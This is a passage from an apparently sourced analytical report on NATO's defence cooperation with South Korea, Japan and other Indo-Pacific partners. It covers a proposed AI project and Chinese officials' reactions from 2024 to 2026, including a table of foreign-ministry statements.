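South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, called for joint work on defence technology on 7 July 2026, at the defence industry forum of the Ankara summit. Sullivan had announced the AI project at the 2024 forum. Yi (2026), in *President calls for higher level of defense partnership between Korea, NATO*, reports that Lee proposed a "Korea-NATO Defense Industry Partnership 2.0", in which South Korea and NATO would move beyond arms sales to researching, producing and operating weapons together. Lee compared this with the way members of the International Energy Agency jointly manage their strategic oil reserves in a crisis.

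Lee described the military use of AI, drones and robotics as decisive in modern war. He used this point to argue for cooperation, but Yi reports no proposal for an AI programme. When Lee asked for more joint research, he cited existing programmes on ammunition and space as models. A working AI project would have been a natural third example, though Yi's article only summarises the speech and doesn't mention the flagship projects. Lee's proposal was also for South Korea and NATO, without the other three partners.

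NATO officials have discussed similar subjects in separate talks. On 26 September 2025 Tarja Jaakkola, the assistant secretary general for defence industry, innovation and armaments, opened the first staff dialogue with South Korea's arms procurement agency. NATO said the dialogue was about industrial production and military capabilities. Before the Ankara summit she visited Seoul and Tokyo, where the talks covered common standards, innovation, space and supply chains, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO deepens defence ties with South Korea, Japan amid Indo-Pacific focus*.

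Outside experts made comparable suggestions in July 2026, though without linking them to the AI project. The APLN paper recommends that cooperation progress from exports and local assembly to "advanced joint design and development", and that the partners make more use of NATO's Conference of National Armaments Directors. *What's Left of NATO's Asia Engagement?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, forecasts more exchange of lessons from Ukraine and more joint development of weapons.

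### Exchange, standards or joint development

The AI project could be an exchange of views on policy, an attempt to agree common standards, or a plan to develop AI systems together. The evidence best supports an exchange of views. Officials use "engaging" through an expert group to mean talks, and the defence ministers' meeting of October 2024 was a discussion. An exchange would also cost little, need little classified information and suit all four partners. It also fits Abbott's broader judgement that the partnership has struggled to get beyond dialogue. However, the public record does not show that the experts exchanged anything.

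Common standards are a plausible aim of the project. In their strategy, the Allies expect to work with partners on "norms and standards" for responsible military AI. At The Hague in 2025, Rutte and the four partners also promised to pursue "the same standards, where appropriate", though they were referring to their forces in general, not AI specifically. In *Primed for Deterrence*, a NATO-funded study, Simón, Fiott and colleagues (2025) recommend that NATO and the four create common standards and principles. They expect governments to do most of the practical work bilaterally or in small groups, which could then use those standards. Developing common standards would be a sensible job for an AI expert group, but no common AI standard or draft has come to light.

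The evidence is weakest for joint development. Sullivan spoke of "joint projects", but he applied the phrase to all four flagship projects, including one that the White House described a day later as exchanging information. The partners already develop weapons with individual Allies outside these projects. Decode39's *NATO's Indo-Pacific connection is getting more concrete*, for example, mentions the Global Combat Air Programme, in which Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom are building a fighter aircraft.

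Sharing sensitive technology is difficult even for small groups of countries. Abbott reports that Japan's production of PAC-3 missile interceptors fell behind partly because of restrictions on making the American-designed seeker, which guides the missile to its target. Governments developing military AI together would probably face similar controls on software and data, and 36 countries would find those harder to negotiate than three.

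## Chinese reactions and the replies to them

In the week of the Washington Summit, Chinese officials criticised NATO nearly every day. They objected to its growing ties with Asia and to the Allies' accusation that China had become a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war against Ukraine. But they did not discuss the four flagship projects in any of their published statements from that month, even though a reporter from a state newspaper asked the foreign ministry about three of them.

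### What Chinese officials said in July 2024

On 8 July, before the leaders met, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian told NATO to keep to its role as a "regional defensive organization", according to The Express Tribune's *China tells NATO to avoid 'causing chaos' ahead of US summit*. When a reporter asked him the next day about NATO's plans to work with the four partners, Lin said NATO should not use China "to justify its insertion into the Asia-Pacific", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2024* (2024). He repeated the objection more briefly at the ministry's 10 July briefing.

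He was much harsher at his briefing on 11 July, after the Allies had issued their declaration. He called it "a scaremongering piece about the Asia-Pacific" and said that China had lodged a protest with NATO. He cited the alliance's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia and the wars in Afghanistan and Libya as evidence that chaos follows wherever NATO goes. The Chinese mission to the European Union protested on the same day. CGTN's *Chinese Mission to EU slams NATO's smears and attacks* (2024), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster, quotes the mission's spokesperson objecting to "obvious lies and smears".

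State media mostly repeated the officials' statements. The news agency Xinhua relayed Lin's answer in *China strongly opposes NATO's Washington summit declaration* (2024). The newspaper Global Times went further in an editorial, *NATO's 'globalization' can only accelerate its failure* (2024), which argued that NATO has to keep creating enemies to survive.

China's defence ministry was slower to react. Nobody asked about NATO at its briefing on 12 July. On 25 July the ministry's spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, called the alliance a "sower of wars and chaos", in the ministry's English version of the text. A report by the Russian state news agency TASS, *Chinese defense ministry blames NATO for wars in Afghanistan, Iraq, Ukraine*, confirms the date and the speaker.

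| Date, July 2024 | Speaker | On NATO in Asia | On Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Lin, foreign ministry | Keep to a regional role | NATO caused chaos in Europe |
| 9 | Lin | Do not use China as a justification | China's position is objective |
| 10 | Lin | Do not incite confrontation | – |
| 11 | Lin | Ties with China's neighbours harm China's interests | The "enabler" charge is baseless |
| 11 | Mission to the EU | Asia is not a "wrestling ground" for rivals | China supplies no lethal weapons |
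| 11 | Global Times | NATO wants to divide Asia as it divided Europe | Aid to Ukraine keeps NATO tied to Washington |
| 12 | Lin | Partners should not spearhead NATO's extension | NATO's chief is shifting blame |
| 25 | Zhang, defence ministry | NATO lures countries into opposing China | NATO countries profit from the war |

### Near misses on the projects

On 11 July, a Global Times reporter asked Lin about NATO's plans for programmes with the four partners in "AI, cybersecurity, disinformation, and deterring China". The official lists include support for Ukraine, not deterring China. Lin spoke at length about NATO's history, Ukraine and military ties in Asia, but did not address the programmes.

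A Voice of America report carried by Capital FM (2024), a Kenyan broadcaster, seems to present a Chinese statement on another matter as a reaction to the four projects. It describes the projects and then quotes China accusing NATO, "in response", of inciting bloc confrontation. The quotation closely matches what Lin said at his briefing on 12 July, when a reporter asked about the American hope of making cooperation between NATO and the four partners permanent.

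Lin did react to another kind of joint cyber work, a public accusation of hacking. On 9 July Australia's cyber security agency accused a Chinese state-backed group, APT40, of repeatedly hacking governments across the Pacific. According to the reporter who raised it, agencies from the other three partners and from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany had signed the report. Lin dismissed it as a smear and warned the signatories against "serving as the cat's paw at their own expense". The four partners and several Allies had thus provoked Beijing within hours by publishing an accusation together, without NATO or a flagship project.

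The nearest Chinese remark on the AI project came on 11 July, when a reporter asked Lin about China's own progress in AI. He said that innovation should be shared and that countries that "decouple" and build fences would hurt themselves. His criticism could apply to an AI project reserved for democracies, but he did not mention NATO.

Chinese officials may have ignored the projects because the declaration gave them much more to criticize. It is also hard to present the rehabilitation of wounded soldiers as a threat to China.

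### Is NATO expanding into Asia?

China objects to NATO's involvement in Asia regardless of the details of any project. Chinese officials ask why NATO, which describes itself as a regional defensive alliance, needs ever closer military ties on the other side of the world. On 12 July Lin said that Northeast Asia had already suffered from war and rival blocs, and that the region's own countries had built its present peace and prosperity. He and the other spokesmen argue that NATO gains its security at the expense of others. If Japan and South Korea tie their forces more closely to NATO's, China may feel less safe and arm itself further, which would leave Japan and South Korea less safe too.

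NATO's basic reply is that it cooperates with the four partners without promising to defend them. According to the APLN working group's paper, NATO never intended to project military power into the Indo-Pacific and has a strict geographic remit. In *Indo-Pacific Expectations for NATO*, Shihoko Goto of the Wilson Center, an American think tank, expects political and legal limits to prevent "any direct engagement" there, though she favours regular meetings and shared intelligence. NATO's reply is a good answer to the claim that it is expanding as a defence pact, since no Asian country has joined.

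It is a weaker answer to the broader complaint, because armies that share intelligence and use the same standards can fight together more easily whether or not a treaty obliges them to. *The 'Asianification' of NATO Runs Counter to Regional Peace*, a commentary that Watching America translated, apparently from the Chinese press, makes roughly this case. It objects to the inclusion of the four partners in NATO's framework for making forces compatible. It also lists European military activity in Asia, including a British carrier group and a German frigate in 2021, and Germany's part in an exercise in Australia in 2023. These were mostly decisions by individual countries, and the commentary moves rather quickly from "NATO countries" to NATO. But if Beijing had to plan for a war, it would probably count the ships without worrying much about whether the mission was NATO's or a single country's.

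Some Chinese specialists are concerned with the whole American alliance system, not just NATO. In June 2024 Senior Colonel Cao Yanzhong, a researcher at China's Institute of War Studies, asked the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, whether Washington was creating an Asian version of NATO. NewsNation's *To counter China, NATO and its Asian partners are moving closer* lists the smaller groupings that had prompted the question, such as the one between the United States, Britain and Australia. Austin replied that his country was simply working with like-minded countries. His reply explains why these countries cooperate, but it does little to reassure China, which they regard as a threat.

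NATO leaders have also made Beijing's case easier to argue. The question to Lin on 9 July quoted Stoltenberg as saying that "our security is not regional, it is global". Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said much the same at the summit, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Both were describing threats, not proposing to defend Asia. But their remarks are in some tension with NATO's description of itself as a regional alliance, and a Chinese official can quote them to make that point.

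The partners' own explanation starts with Russia's military cooperation with North Korea, which they condemned in a joint statement at the Washington Summit. RUSI's *NATO Emerges as a Platform for Coordinating Indo-Pacific Security Policies* reports that the statement linked this cooperation to peace in both the Euro-Atlantic and the Indo-Pacific. On this view, North Korea had already joined the European conflict by arming Russia, so NATO did not bring that conflict to Asia. Japan still argues this way. At Ankara in July 2026, Foreign Minister Motegi Toshimitsu again called the security of the two regions "inseparable" (Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Extraordinary Press Conference by Foreign Minister MOTEGI Toshimitsu*, 2026).

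On 9 July 2024, a Bloomberg reporter asked Lin why China objected to Asian countries working with NATO when it had declined to comment on Russia and North Korea, which had just revived their Cold War alliance on China's border. Lin replied that the alliance was a matter between "two sovereign states", and repeated that NATO should stop forming exclusive clubs. He did not explain why Japan or New Zealand, which are also sovereign states, should have less freedom to choose their partners.

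Lin had a similar difficulty over Belarus, where Chinese troops were training that week a few kilometres from the Polish border. He called the training normal and said it targeted nobody, which is also how NATO governments tend to describe their own exercises in Asia. China says military cooperation should not target or harm a third party, but each side judges its own intentions generously.

China is one of the subjects of the partnership, though. RUSI reports that the four partners' meeting in Washington covered the South China Sea and China's support for Russia. The APLN working group recommends preparing public messages for a crisis over Taiwan and planning non-military support, such as coordinated sanctions. The group thinks neither NATO nor the four partners would intervene by force as a group. Its proposals fall far short of creating an Asian NATO, but a Chinese reader could fairly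 conclude that some people around the partnership are thinking about a conflict with China.

### The "decisive enabler" charge

The Allies based their charge mainly on trade in dual-use goods. On 11 July 2024 a reporter told Lin that the draft declaration listed weapon components, equipment and raw materials that Russia's arms industry uses. China's mission to the EU replied that China never supplied lethal weapons to either side and strictly controlled exports of dual-use goods, including civilian drones. It also defended "normal trade" with Russia.

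The first part of that reply does not answer the charge, since a country can sustain another country's arms industry without shipping finished weapons. The claim about export controls does address it, but the mission gave no figures that would let outsiders judge how well the controls work.

Lin said that over 60 percent of Russia's imported military components and dual-use items came from the United States and other Western countries, and that Western trade with Russia had exceeded $130 billion the previous year. He named no source for either figure. His figures also seem to conflict with the American estimate that about 90 percent of Russia's semiconductors came from China, but both could be right if, for example, an American-designed chip sold to a Russian factory by a Chinese trader is counted as Western in one and as a Chinese export in the other. Lin's figures suggest that Western companies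 have poor control over where their products end up, but they do not show that Chinese trade is unimportant to Russia.

### Doubts among Allies and partners

Some people who favour the partnership share part of Beijing's worry. The APLN working group warns of trouble with trading partners, and also that closer institutional ties might "risk validating adversarial narratives of NATO expansion". It doesn't name China in either warning, but China is the obvious candidate. Chinese officials were vaguer in July 2024, telling the partners that they were endangering the region's stability and prosperity but announcing no trade penalty.

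There is less evidence of similar doubts inside NATO, since the worry the APLN experts report there is about distraction from Europe, not about offending Beijing. Global Times cited Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, as proof of European complaints about NATO's stance on China. He had warned in Newsweek that NATO would be "committing suicide" if it chose conflict over cooperation. But the warning, as Global Times reported it, is about conflict in general, and Hungary joined the other Allies in issuing the declaration.

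### From The Hague to Ankara

Chinese officials kept the same main arguments in 2025 and 2026 but adapted them to NATO's latest statements. The Hague summit of June 2025 was largely about military spending, and Rutte cited China's military build-up as one reason to spend more, according to *Beijing asks NATO to stop hyping up tensions and vilifying China* (Zhou, 2025). On 26 June, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun accused NATO officials of defaming China's normal military development to justify their budgets. He also said NATO was using the link between European and Asian security as a pretext to reach into Asia (CGTN, 2025). The defence ministry's Zhang called NATO a "war machine" the same day, according to *NATO chided over remarks about China* (Jiang, 2025).

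A year later, the dispute was again about Ukraine. Rutte said China was helping Russia evade sanctions, and on 18 June 2026 Lin responded by calling NATO "a Cold War relic", as reported in Xinhua's *China urges NATO to do serious soul-searching on its role* (2026). At the Ankara summit in July, Rutte called China, North Korea and Iran "key enablers" of the war, according to Moldova Suverană's *Prima reacție a Beijingului după deciziile luate la summitul NATO*, which drew on the Spanish news agency EFE.

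The foreign ministry's reply on 9 July was fairly mild. A foreign reporter asked about NATO's concerns over China's technology, military activity and ties with Russia. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, answered that NATO had clear geographic boundaries and should stop bringing up China all the time, according to The Paper, a Shanghai news site. Xinhua's *NATO needs stop finding fault with China at every turn* (2026) quotes her as saying that China "never threatens anyone". The Paper mentions no formal protest like the one in 2024. China may have had less to protest about, since the Ankara declaration left out the Indo-Pacific.

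Global Times was harsher and blamed Japan more. After a Chinese submarine fired a missile in what Beijing called routine training, Rutte said on the eve of the summit that NATO "cannot be naive about China". In *NATO chief's hyping of China's routine missile test*, Shen and Li (2026) quote Chinese observers who accuse Japan and several other countries of trying to draw NATO deeper into Asia. In July 2024, Zhang had described NATO as luring countries in the region, but these observers put some of the responsibility on the partners. None of these later reports mentions the flagship projects.

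### Declared positions and actual policy

Official statements are much better evidence of the position a government wants others to hear than of what its leaders think privately. In July 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, reportedly told the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, that Beijing did not want Russia to lose in Ukraine, because the United States might then turn its attention to China. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, July 11, 2025* (2025) notes that the remark appears in neither side's official account of the meeting. Mao neither confirmed nor denied it, and repeated that China was not a party to the war. If the report is accurate, China's leaders also see the two regions as closely linked, although their spokesmen criticise NATO for saying so.

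The statements are also little evidence of what China did in response to the partnership. On 11 July 2024 Taiwan reported 66 Chinese military aircraft around the island within 24 hours, a high number even by recent standards. When a reporter asked Lin whether this was related to the NATO summit, he referred the question to other authorities. It is equally unclear whether Chinese criticism influenced the partners. Three of their four leaders stayed away from Ankara, but the public record does not connect their absence to pressure from Beijing.
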